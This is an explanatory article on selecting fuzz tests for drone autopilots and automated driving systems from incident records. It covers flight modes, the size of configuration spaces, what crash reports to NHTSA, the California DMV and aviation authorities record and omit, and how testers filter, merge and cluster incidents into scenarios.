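# Choosing fuzz tests for drones and autonomous vehicles from incident reports

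## Fuzz testing, scenarios and the size of the configuration space

Fuzz testing means running a system many times with automatically varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. For a program that reads image files, one run takes milliseconds, and a tester can do millions overnight. Drones and self-driving cars are much slower to test because each run is a whole simulated flight or drive. The outcome depends on hundreds of settings, on what people do and when they do it, and on wind, roads and traffic. A tester with one or two computers can do several thousand runs in a couple of weeks. No computer could list every possible combination, so someone has to choose which few thousand to try.

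One way to choose fuzz tests is to start from an incident report, which can be any record of something that went wrong in use, from a developer's issue ticket to an official crash report. The tester turns the report into a bounded situation, rebuilds it in a simulator and varies it. Fuzz testing of any kind is still uncommon in robotics. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and counted eight on fuzzing, compared with 41 on field testing.

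### Scenarios, concrete tests and seeds

A scenario describes a situation for testing a vehicle, giving the place, the actors, the events and their order. For example, a drone flies a route that crosses a geofence, and the remote pilot takes over by hand. A geofence is a virtual boundary that triggers a set response, such as turning back, when the drone reaches it, and the remote pilot is the person legally in charge of the flight. No simulator can run this description as written, because it lacks values such as the wind speed, the throttle position, the geofence response and the moment of the takeover. Once the tester has fixed every such value, the scenario becomes a concrete test.

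Engineers who test cars put a step between the written description of a scenario and the concrete test. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) call the written description a functional scenario. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, and picking one value from each range gives a concrete scenario. They assume that a logical scenario always covers less than the functional one, since nobody can list every parameter that matters. A tester who turns an incident report into parameters and ranges therefore loses part of the incident.

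The configuration space is every combination of settings, states, actions and conditions that a tester could vary. Its size depends on the tester's choices as much as on the vehicle. Adding a second wind direction doubles it. Leaving out the weather shrinks it but does not make the drone safer in strong wind.

A fuzzer is a program that generates variations of a starting scenario, called the seed. Fuzzers for ordinary software usually track which parts of the code each input reaches and favour inputs that reach new ones. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for testing how people and small drones interact. Its fuzzer instead combines missions, human roles, drone states, human actions and wind conditions that the tester lists. Each human action has preconditions, for example that the drone is already flying and under automatic control. If the flight never meets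 them, the run has tested nothing and counts as invalid rather than as a pass. The test oracle is the rule that sorts runs into passed, failed and invalid.

Nearly all such runs take place in simulation, where the real control software flies or drives a virtual vehicle and receives computed sensor readings. Testers of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, often use the Gazebo simulator, as did *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025). They can run the autopilot on an ordinary computer (software-in-the-loop) or on the circuit board that would fly (hardware-in-the-loop). Simulation is cheap and repeatable, and nobody gets hurt, but it doesn't fully match real performance. Chur and colleagues list friction, the bending of materials and sensor noise among the sources of difference, so testers still have to check simulated failures on a real vehicle.

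Regulators have begun to give simulation a formal role. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, and its requirements for credible testing include using validated virtual environments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### The layers of a drone

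Two layers of software and a remote pilot can all affect how a drone flies. The lower layer, the flight controller, reads the sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second. PX4 and ArduPilot are the best-known open-source programs for this job. The upper layer, the application software, runs on a second onboard computer and handles the mission, such as where to search and when to move to the next point. The remote pilot can take over from the ground with a hand controller.

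The flight mode connects them. It is a setting of the flight controller that determines who or what steers the drone and how. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* divides the modes into manual and autonomous ones, and small differences between modes matter a good deal. In Position mode, a drone brakes and holds its place when the pilot releases the sticks. In Stabilized mode, it levels out but keeps drifting with its momentum and the wind, and it does not hold its height. In Return mode, it flies home and lands. In Offboard mode, it follows positions or speeds that another computer sends. According to ArduPilot's *Flight Modes*, ArduPilot's software for multi-rotor drones has 25 built-in modes, about ten of them in regular use.

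The application software has its own states, such as taking off, flying to a waypoint and hovering. At any moment, a flight is in one application state and one flight mode, and either can change while the other stays the same. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) presents SaFUZZ, a fuzzer built to look for failures in these changes. The software under test was Drone Response, a search-and-rescue platform with 28 application states.

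Any of the layers can change the flight mode: the pilot can flip a switch, the application can send a command, and the flight controller can change mode by itself when a fault, such as a low battery or a lost radio signal, triggers an automatic response called a failsafe. PX4 blocks some modes until certain conditions are met, such as having a satellite position fix, so a request does not always change the mode. Failsafes can exist in two layers at once. Chambers and colleagues give the example of developers who set the flight controller to react after 60 seconds without a signal and the application to react after 20, so that the application has a chance to recover first. Each rule is sensible alone, but whether they work together depends on what else happens in the 40 seconds between them.

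People lose track of such changes too. The SaFUZZ paper cites a 2020 crash in which a drone automatically left its position-holding mode because its satellite and compass signals were unreliable. The operator did not notice at first and lost control.

Flaws in this software remain common. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to read the code of PX4 and ArduPilot, propose logic flaws, write simulator tests for them and check the flight logs. They manually verified 105 previously unknown flaws. One appears when an operator changes the recorded altitude of the home position during a PX4 flight. The drone keeps flying towards the old target height while the software checks its arrival against the new one, so the check never succeeds and the drone can circle indefinitely. Because the program keeps running, a fuzzer that checks only for software crashes would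 miss the flaw.

### The modules of a self-driving car

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and hardware that drive a vehicle without a human driver. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design as a chain. Perception software uses data from cameras, radar and laser scanners to work out where the car is and what surrounds it. Planning software predicts how other road users will move and picks a path. Control software turns the path into steering and braking. Some newer systems replace these three stages with one neural network that maps sensor data directly to commands, so testers have no intermediate results to inspect.

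An error in an early module does not always affect how the vehicle drives. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a camera that misses the car ahead for a single frame because of sudden glare. The tracking software will very likely fill the gap, but a longer miss, at speed and close behind another car, could cause a collision. A list of module errors is therefore a poor guide to which crashes will happen, which is a reason to test the whole system in a scenario as well as each module alone.

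An autonomous vehicle normally has no driver to switch modes, so the drone tester's questions about who is in charge mostly don't apply. The tester asks about other road users instead. A pedestrian stepping out half a second later can make the difference between a stop and a collision, much as a late mode switch can change the outcome for a drone.

### Settings, actions and surroundings

*ADGFUZZ* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the inputs of drones and similar vehicles into configuration parameters, commands and data from the environment. If the timing of commands is included, these three categories cover most of what a tester can vary.

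Controller parameters are numbers that someone sets, usually before takeoff, such as the maximum tilt or how sharply the drone corrects a roll. ArduPilot's multi-rotor software has more than 4,000 of them, including the simulator's own variables. *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (2021) points out that trying all values of even a few hundred would take too long, and the study tested only parameters likely to affect the drone's angle and rate of turn. Varying parameters tests whether somebody could set the drone up badly and get no warning.

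Operator actions are what people do during a flight, such as changing the mode, moving the throttle, cutting the motors or sending the drone home. ArduPilot accepts 164 different commands, far fewer than the 4,000 parameters, but testers also need to vary the timing of each action because it can change the outcome. In one SaFUZZ test, a simulated pilot requested Position mode during takeoff. When the request came within the first second, the software ignored it in all 20 runs. Between one and five seconds, the request failed in 13 of 20 runs. After five seconds it never failed, so testing only late requests would have missed the problem.

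A drone's surroundings include wind, satellite reception and magnetic interference. For a car's surroundings, Zhang and colleagues use a six-layer model: the road itself, signs and other infrastructure, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather, and digital information such as maps. They call the number of possible driving scenarios "virtually infinite". Fuzzers for cars tend to cover only part of this range. Roberts, Teply and colleagues (2025) note in *FuzzSense* that separate tools target the scenario, the sensors or the vehicle's dynamics, and they propose a framework to run these tools together.

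Some faults appear only when different kinds of conditions combine. Wang and colleagues describe a bug in the ArduPilot code that moves an imaginary target point along the route for the drone to follow. The point never advanced at less than a tenth of its normal rate. This worked in calm air, but when strong wind held the drone back, the point could get so far ahead that the software marked a waypoint as reached while the drone was still hundreds of metres away. The developers fixed this by letting the minimum rate fall to zero.

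Comparing studies by the size of their configuration spaces or the share of runs that fail is misleading. In *Exploration of Failures in an sUAS Controller Software Product Line*, Purandare and Cohen (2024) varied 50 PX4 parameters. About 15% of configurations failed with one parameter changed, and almost 40% with two. SaFUZZ varied mostly modes, actions, timing and conditions, and about 0.7% of its runs failed.

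The difference in failure rates does not mean that one drone is fifty times safer than the other, because the studies chose their tests differently. Purandare and Cohen deliberately included the lowest and highest permitted values of each parameter, where failures are likely, and counted a flight as failed if the drone did not reach every waypoint in time. SaFUZZ started with a drone that flew properly and tested whether it responded correctly to a particular event. HIFuzz left out low-level tuning and assumed a flightworthy drone. A high failure rate may only mean that the tester chose harsh values, and even a low rate may include a failure that would crash an aircraft.

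### How long the runs would take

Purandare and Cohen allowed each of their 50 parameters five values, the default and four others. That gives 5⁵⁰ combinations, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which is too many to test however fast computers become.

Smaller spaces are more instructive. Chambers and colleagues built one around a single geofence incident, with one drone and one pilot, and arrived at about 160,524 configurations before counting the exact timing of each action. They ran 700 simulated tests, less than half of one percent. Could they have run them all? SaFUZZ provides a realistic speed. It made 11,160 tests in 248 hours on one eight-core desktop machine:

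248 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 11,160 tests = 80 seconds per test.

The figure of 80 seconds per test is the rate at which results came out. Tests could run in parallel, so a single flight may well last longer. Purandare and Cohen's flights each took four to eight minutes of computing. At 80 seconds per test, the times are as follows.

| What the tester runs | Number of tests | Time on one machine |
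|---|---|---|
| The SaFUZZ tests | 11,160 | 10 days |
| Every configuration in the geofence space, once | 160,524 | 149 days |
| The same, 20 times in each of three timing bands | 9,631,440 | 24 years |
| Every combination of 50 parameters with five values | 8.9 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10²⁹ years |

Timing and repetition alone raise the total from 149 days to 24 years. Both belong in the count because, in the takeoff example, early, middle and late requests gave different results, and identical requests in the middle band sometimes worked and sometimes did not. A single run in that band could easily have passed. A heavily loaded server can also delay a process and make a flight fail when nothing was wrong with it, so Purandare and Cohen reran every failing configuration. Three timing bands are a coarse choice, but testing every millisecond of a ten-second window, once each, would take about 4,000 years.

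More machines help up to a point. Purandare and Cohen used 50 computing nodes in parallel, and 50 machines like the SaFUZZ one would cut 24 years to about six months. A well-funded company could manage that for one incident and one version of the software. But the main branch of Drone Response gained 889 commits, or recorded code changes, in the 18 months that the SaFUZZ team followed it. At that rate, the tested version would be about 300 commits out of date by the end of a six-month campaign. Testers therefore have to sample even a bounded space.

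### From the record to the retest

Testing that starts from incidents follows a fairly fixed order. The tester collects incident reports and selects the few that justify the computing time. The tester then turns each selected report into a scenario with parameters and ranges, which usually requires filling in missing details. Concrete tests are sampled from these ranges systematically, at random, or with a search that learns from earlier runs. An oracle judges the results, and people examine the failures because some turn out to be mistakes in the oracle. The tester repeats the tests that produced real failures on a real vehicle where that is safe. After the developers change the software, the tester reruns the failing tests and others near them, because a repair can break something that used to work.

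## What incident reports contain and what they leave out

Developers file incident reports to get bugs fixed, and regulators require them to find defective vehicles, so people rarely write them with simulation in mind. Testers who collect these reports have to know what each kind usually omits and which failures it never covers.

### Issue trackers and flight logs

A development team's own issue tracker is the record closest to the software. The University of Notre Dame team behind SaFUZZ took incidents from its own tracker. Filing is voluntary, so an issue exists only if someone notices a problem and thinks it worth writing down. It usually has a title, a description, comments from colleagues and perhaps a link to the code change that fixed the problem. People write issues for colleagues who know the system, so they often leave out the software version, the settings or the weather.

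Flight logs fill many of these gaps because the drone records them whether or not anything goes wrong. PX4 and ArduPilot both store time-stamped positions, sensor readings, mode changes and stick movements. A tester can use these to find when a pilot took over, to within a fraction of a second. The flight controller's log does not cover the application software, so the tester also needs the application's log and has to line up the two clocks. Wind appears only as an estimate, if at all. A log can show that a pilot suddenly raised the throttle, but not why, because it doesn't record what the pilot believed the drone was doing.

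Open-source projects publish their trackers, so outsiders can use them too. The largest collection for self-driving cars comes from two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Apollo, which is made by the Chinese company Baidu. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) searched about 15,000 merged pull requests (accepted code changes) for words such as "fix" and "fault", and ended up with 1,331 bug fixes, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware. Fixes to path planning, data flow and configuration were among the most common.

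Autoware had only 559 issues on file in that study, so at least 434 of its 993 fixes had no issue of their own, and a tester who searched only the issue list for seeds would miss them. Chen and colleagues kept only fixes that changed a single file, so that several bugs in one pull request would not confuse the analysis. That rule makes sense in a study of repairs, but it may well exclude bugs in which two parts of the software disagree, such as failsafes in different layers, because repairing them can mean changing several files.

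Earlier studies counted bugs in similar ways. Garcia and colleagues examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware in 2020 and sorted them by cause and symptom. Chen and colleagues started from the same categories, which include failed builds, display errors and wrong documentation as well as poor lane keeping and mishandled traffic lights. A tester could turn only some of these bugs into driving scenarios.

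For drones, Dinghua Wang and colleagues collected 569 bugs from PX4 and ArduPilot in 2021 and judged 168 of them, about 30%, to be specific to drones. Di Sorbo and colleagues classified the hazards and accidents that people described in the issues and pull requests of drone projects. They also trained fairly simple machine-learning classifiers to find safety-related sentences, with precision and recall of about 80%. Such a classifier can reduce the amount of text someone has to read, but it will miss about one relevant sentence in five.

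Bug records and crash records can contain quite different information about the same software. Tang and colleagues studied 235 bugs in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program that owners install in their own cars. In September 2026, US regulators opened an investigation of OpenPilot and its developer, comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured eleven, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). Five crashes of one type give a tester an obvious scenario but don't show which code to suspect, and a bug fix, which does identify the code, rarely describes what was happening on the road.

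### Crash reports to US regulators

The main public source on self-driving crashes in the United States is the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The order requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The version in force in 2026, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and lasts until April 2028. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

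The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. A crash on a public road counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA chose this window to allow for handovers between driver and software, and for confusion about which is in control.

The company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed. Other ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company reports only crashes in which its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. NHTSA expects about 5,400 ADS crashes and 3,700 Level 2 crashes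 a year under these rules.

The form has fields for the vehicle, the month and time, its speed and movement before the crash, road type, weather, injuries, towing and air bags, followed by a free-text narrative. Another field records whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed the system for. An older field list, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), has separate entries for system, hardware and software versions. The current form asks only for the version of the automation feature, so a tester may be unable to identify the exact software.

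NHTSA removes the day of the crash and anything that could identify a person from the public version of a report, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Companies can also claim confidentiality for three of the fields most useful to a tester: the software version, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) asked how much the public can learn from such redacted records.

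NHTSA does not check the facts before a company files. It wants early notice, so companies must report even allegations and update their reports if they learn more. In May, it also declined to require signal timing or live traffic data, because it can ask for details when it investigates. In one information request to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, NHTSA demanded all video from 30 seconds before contact to the end of each crash. Such video is much closer to what a simulation needs, but the public data doesn't include it.

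California has collected its own reports since 2014. Companies testing self-driving cars there must file form OL 316 after a crash that causes injury, death or any amount of property damage. The form covers the weather, each vehicle's movement before the collision and whether the car was in autonomous or conventional mode. The published forms often include the exact location, so a tester can look up the lanes and junctions on a map. For example, one report released by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) concerns a six-vehicle crash involving a Waymo car on January 25 at Lilac Place near Vin Scully Avenue in Los Angeles.

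The box for autonomous or conventional mode can be misleading. In a report from the California DMV (2024), a Waymo test driver took manual control immediately before an oncoming SUV hit the car, so the ADS was not engaged at impact. A tester who searched only for crashes in autonomous mode would miss this case, but NHTSA's 30-second window would include it because the software had been driving until just before the impact.

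### The Scottsdale crash of June 2026

One crash report shows how much a tester can learn from public records. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-15547* republishes Waymo's report on a crash in Scottsdale, Arizona. At 2:53 a.m. one day in June 2026, a driverless Waymo car was waiting at a red light. An SUV approached from behind at high speed, swerved left across two lanes into the Waymo's lane, then steered right and hit the rear right side of the stopped car. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries.

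The narrative wrongly places Scottsdale in California. The location field has Arizona, the investigating agency is the Scottsdale Police Department, and the time is in Mountain Time. The mistake was most likely in Waymo's own report. The Machine Record, another site that republishes crash reports, has the same wording, so the error probably did not arise in copying, and NHTSA redacts companies' reports but does not correct them before publishing.

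Other Waymo reports from that month have similar slips. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-15660* lists the crash time as "3:96 PM", and its *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-15580* has Scottsdale in the location field but Phoenix in the narrative. Republishers can also add errors. For example, The Machine Record lists a different report number among its sources for the Scottsdale case. A tester should look up the report number in NHTSA's file and compare the narrative with the coded fields, especially before giving the report to a language model that builds simulations from crash reports.

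Even with the state corrected, the report leaves a lot open.

| Part of the scene | In the report | Still needed for a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Scottsdale; street names redacted | The intersection, its lanes and the speed limit |
| Time and weather | June, 2:53 a.m., clear | The date, street lighting |
| Waymo car | Stopped, facing east, in the right-hand one of two left-turn lanes | Distance to the stop line, time spent waiting, free space around it |
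| SUV | "High rate of speed", moved left across two lanes, then right | Speed, starting lane, steering and braking over time |
| Other traffic | None mentioned | Whether vehicles stood ahead or alongside |
| Impact | SUV's front left against the Waymo's rear right; both towed; air bags in the SUV only | Speed and angle at impact, where the vehicles came to rest |
| Software | Fifth-generation ADS, version 11, engaged | When it detected the SUV, and whether it reacted |

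The narrative doesn't give the SUV's speed, which affects whether a stopped car would have time to do anything, such as move forward into a gap. The SUV would cover the last 100 metres in 3.7 seconds at 60 mph and in 2.5 seconds at 90 mph. Both speeds are fast for a city street, and the narrative fits either.

The location is easier to recover. Waymo (2025) explained in the release notes for its public safety data that NHTSA's amended form no longer has an address field, but that Waymo writes the address in the narrative. Although NHTSA redacts the address, Waymo publishes it with the date in its own download, listed by NHTSA's report number. A tester can use the address to find the road layout on a map. The police report may help establish the SUV's path, and Waymo requests police reports to check how serious injuries were. The Waymo car's sensor recordings are probably the best evidence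 of the SUV's speed. An outside tester without access to them has to use ranges of values for speed and steering.

### Files on human drivers' crashes

NHTSA has far more detailed files on crashes that involved no automation. The Crash Injury Research programme (CIREN) has more than 2,500 reports with diagrams. Its cases come from participating trauma centres that treated a seriously injured occupant. Investigators reconstruct each crash and match the injuries to parts of the vehicle. For the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey (NMVCCS), investigators went to the scenes of more than 5,000 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and concentrated on the moments before impact. Both sources provide measured scenes and vehicle paths, which the Scottsdale report lacks, but no information about how driving software behaves.

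Human drivers also crash in different situations. Waymo publishes a comparison covering 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had about 180 crashes with reported injuries in that distance, and human drivers would have had about 1,020. The mix differed as much as the total:

| Type of injury crash | Share among human drivers | Share among Waymo cars |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 39% | 8% |
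| One vehicle running into the back of another | 17% | 48% |

If a tester drew seeds from human drivers' crash files in proportion to how common each crash type is, about two fifths would be intersection crashes, which are now a small part of Waymo's record. That mix may still suit a less mature system, since nobody knows whether it would handle intersections as well as Waymo's does. If a system has its own crash record, the tester can choose crash types from that record and take details from the human files, such as how fast other drivers turn and when they brake. The software under test then replaces one of the human drivers.

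### Drone reports to aviation authorities

Drone reports can leave out crashes that a developer would very much want to know about. Under Part 107, the US rules for small drones, the remote pilot must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within ten days about an accident that seriously injures someone, knocks someone unconscious or causes more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. If a drone loses control over an empty field and destroys only itself, the pilot doesn't have to report it.

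NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) covers some of what the FAA misses. It is voluntary and confidential, and accepts reports of close calls and mistakes. Pilots often explain what they expected and what surprised them, which no log contains. But NASA removes identifying details and doesn't verify the reports, so a tester usually gets no exact time or place and no flight data.

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) publishes reports on drone accidents, some with data from the drone's log and an analysis by the manufacturer. These are the most complete public drone records of the three, but there are few of them, and the shorter ones rely largely on the operator's account.

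Accounts of this kind can easily stop at the operator's mistake. If a summary of the 2020 crash described earlier recorded only the operator's loss of control, it would leave out the automatic mode change, which is the part worth testing. Car crash records have the same tendency. NMVCCS investigators assigned the "critical reason", the last failure before the crash, to the driver in about 94% of cases, and NHTSA cautioned that this did not mean cause or fault. A log of both the mode changes and the pilot's inputs would fill this gap. Without one, a tester who reads "pilot error" in a report can vary the pilot's actions and the software's warnings together.

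### Thresholds, near misses and mileage

Reporting thresholds determine which incidents enter a database, and they differ between people and companies. Drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Self-driving companies risk penalties if they fail to report a crash. IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to make the two sets of records comparable by reading every narrative from mid-2021 to 2024.

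The researchers began with 1,692 NHTSA records. Removing repeated reports left 977 incidents, and removing those that happened off public roads, happened during manual driving or involved no real crash left 736. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would not have told the police about 78% of these. This judgement is subjective, so at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. Counting only the remaining crashes, driverless Waymo cars had a crash rate per mile 68% below that of human drivers, although the difference ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow.

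The reporting threshold also changed in June 2025. A company no longer has to report a crash in which another driver lightly bumps its stationary self-driving car, but it must report one in which the self-driving car does the bumping. The share of reports in which the automated car hit something would therefore rise even if its driving stayed the same. Waymo thinks the new rule may be suitable for finding problems, but it no longer compares its property-damage crashes with those of human drivers. Testers can follow trends across the change by using crashes with injuries or air bag deployments, which companies had to report both before and after it.

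Near misses are mostly absent from the car data. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to require companies to report them because of the extra work involved. A development team can find its own near misses by searching its logs for sudden braking, triggered failsafes or pilots taking over. ASRS makes some drone near misses public, but outside testers have no comparable source for self-driving cars, so their seeds for car tests come mainly from situations that ended in contact.

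Crash counts also rise with the number of vehicles a company has on the road, but NHTSA doesn't collect fleet mileage. IIHS wants it to, along with standard injury scales, and Waymo supports better reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Waymo's voluntary figures through June 2026 show about 58 injury crashes over 67 million miles in Los Angeles and 52 over 92 million miles in Phoenix. The totals are similar, but the rate per mile was about 50% higher in Los Angeles. Waymo also publishes mileage for map squares of about half a square mile, which a tester can use to compare neighbourhoods.

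For Level 2 systems, mileage data would solve only part of the problem. Some manufacturers receive data from the car almost immediately after a crash. Others may learn of a crash only if the owner calls, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may report more crashes simply because it has better data. Until manufacturers collect crash data more uniformly, comparing crash types within one manufacturer's reports is safer than comparing totals between manufacturers.

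A tester also can't learn from mileage how often a vehicle met a particular situation, such as a car speeding up from behind at a red light. The company could count these encounters in its driving logs, including those that ended harmlessly. An outside tester knows only about the ones that ended in crashes, so can't work out how likely a crash is in that situation.

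## Choosing which incidents to test

Each incident that a tester turns into fuzz tests needs its own scenario and ranges, and often its own oracle, so even a large team can use only a few of the reports it collects. The tester first drops reports that don't apply to the system under test or that the simulator can't reproduce, then merges reports of the same underlying problem and ranks the rest. The tester should also keep a few rare incidents that rank too low to be chosen otherwise. Published studies usually take only some of these steps.

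### How the HIFuzz team chose

For the HIFuzz study, Chambers and colleagues browsed 272 GitHub issues from their own drone system, dated July 24, 2021, to August 31, 2023. They looked for incidents that had happened in the field and involved people, and chose two: a geofence breach and a remote pilot's flawed takeover. They gave no ranking rule and did not say how many issues met their criteria, so another team could have chosen different incidents from the same issues.

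Issue #271, posted on August 3, 2023, is a typical record. During a test flight that day, the flight controller had a wrong altitude reading. The team's missions specified height in metres above sea level, and on the way home the drone flew to a waypoint "alarmingly close to the ground". The remote pilot had to take control immediately. The issue describes a likely weakness in the mission format, but it attributes the wrong reading to "several unlucky coincidences" without listing them, and it doesn't include the size of the error or the drone's actual height.

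The team did not choose #271, although it happened in the field, involved a pilot and nearly ended in a crash. They may have had a good reason, since the pilot's actions helped cause the trouble in both chosen incidents, whereas in #271 the pilot only rescued the drone. Readers can't check whether that was the reason without a written selection rule.

### Starting from hazards instead

The SaFUZZ team began with a hazard tree, a diagram that splits broad kinds of failure into specific ways they could happen. One team member with eight years' experience of small drones drew it, guided by types of incident that other researchers had described. It has four branches:

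- changes of state or mode that fail
- failsafes that do not work as intended
- human errors, such as leaving the throttle in a dangerous position
- features that work alone but interfere with each other

Three members of the team then wrote three fuzz specifications, which list the modes, states, actions, conditions and delays to combine. One tested pilots' mode changes during autonomous flight, another tested failsafe actions, and the third combined geofence responses with pilots' commands.

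This approach can find problems that nobody has reported. According to Chambers and colleagues, SaFUZZ revealed eight bugs in an old version of the software, and the developers independently found only one of them over the next 18 months. The issue tracker would have had no direct record of the other seven, though testers might still have exposed some of them by varying a related incident.

A hazard tree can also miss hazards, because it contains only those its author thought of, and the SaFUZZ team did not intend theirs to be exhaustive. Issue #271 doesn't fit neatly into any of the four branches. The three specifications allowed for wind, poor satellite reception and compass interference, but had no separate setting for a wrong altitude. To address such gaps, the team writes a new fuzz specification whenever a simulation or field flight produces a surprise.

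Waymo also combines the two approaches. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company drew up scenarios from its earlier tests, its cars' operating conditions and abilities, and human crash data. Waymo then compared the list with crash databases to confirm that the list covered every known kind of crash. A smaller team could do the same by checking each new incident against its hazard tree and adding a branch when no existing one fits.

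### What a filter throws away

Filters can remove most of a collection. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Txt2Sce*, used a language model to turn California crash reports into simulator files. They started with 387 reports and used a keyword search to remove rear-end collisions, which left 180. They then kept one report from each group of similar ones and dropped simple cases with no other road user or obstacle. They also dropped any report whose sequence of events was contained in another's, leaving 33 seeds.

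The keyword search was probably too crude, because it can't distinguish between a self-driving car that was hit from behind and one that hit the car ahead. The second kind of crash reveals much more about the software. When Ji and colleagues ran variations of their 33 seeds on Autoware, they saw frequent rear-end crashes, which they attributed to weak tracking and prediction of moving objects. Some of the discarded reports might have been good seeds for testing that problem.

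The simulator's limits can rule out even more reports. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) began with 2,295 NHTSA crash records and dropped those with redacted narratives, leaving 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning left or right, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements. This left 235 records, about 12% of the 1,911. The same filter would have excluded the Scottsdale crash because the Waymo car was stationary. A tester should record how many reports each filter removes and read a sample of the removed reports.

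### Merging reports that share a mechanism

An NHTSA investigation shows how many reports can be reduced to a few test scenarios. On May 6, 2026, the agency opened an inquiry into Avride, which operates about 200 self-driving cars and had reported crashes in Dallas and Austin. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened the inquiry, lists 18 reports. Three of them are versions of one crash report, so the reports cover 16 crashes. One crash led to an alleged minor injury. In every crash, an operator was supervising from the driver's seat.

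The investigators watched video of each crash and grouped the crashes by what the Avride car did:

- It changed lanes into another vehicle or into its path.
- It failed to slow or stop for a vehicle in its lane or entering it.
- It struck a stationary object that partly blocked the lane.

NHTSA did not publish a count for each group, and a crash could belong to more than one group. Even so, a tester could start with three scenarios instead of 16 and use the differences between crashes to set the ranges of values to fuzz.

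Crashes that look alike on video can have different causes. A car may fail to slow because its perception software did not detect the vehicle ahead, or because its planning software predicted that the vehicle would move off. An outsider usually has to group incidents by behaviour, but a development team with access to logs can split a group when the causes differ.

In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. The company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers only sideways movements into an adjacent lane, not failures to slow or stationary objects. These movements include ordinary lane changes and abrupt steering to avoid a developing conflict, so they are grouped by a shared failure to leave room for the neighbouring vehicle. Avride found this failure by reviewing its incidents, which it counts as 21, along with near misses and disengagements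 (occasions when the software stopped driving).

Before ranking an incident, a tester should find out which software version was involved, because the fault may already have been fixed. Avride released the main fixes between January 5 and March 26 and finished installing them on April 27, before the investigation opened. A tester who decided in May to test the lane-change crashes would therefore have been checking a repair, which is useful but different from looking for unknown faults.

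### Crash typologies and clustering

Reading thousands of reports to find the mechanism in each one takes too long. An analyst can instead assign each case to a type from a fixed list, called a typology. The best-known typology for cars is in *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007). It sorts about 5.9 million police-reported crashes into 37 types by what was happening just before the crash, such as a car approaching a stopped vehicle. It also gives each type's frequency, economic cost and "functional years lost", which combines years of life lost to deaths with years of normal activity lost to injuries.

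*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses the same 37 types to measure how much a method for generating driving scenarios can cover. Twenty-three of them involve another road user, and public driving data contain the road users and maps needed for 16. Those 16 account for 57.8% of crashes. Such a count shows a tester which types are missing and how common they are, but not whether the missing ones would be hard for a particular car.

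Clustering needs no list of types in advance. In the common k-means method, the analyst turns each report into a row of numbers and chooses how many groups to make, k. The program places k centres among the reports and assigns each report to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its reports and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

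total = Σₖ Σₓ ‖x − cₖ‖²

Here x is a report in group k, cₖ is the centre of that group, and the double bars mean distance. More groups always allow a smaller total, so analysts often plot the total against the number of groups and choose the number where the curve flattens, called the "elbow".

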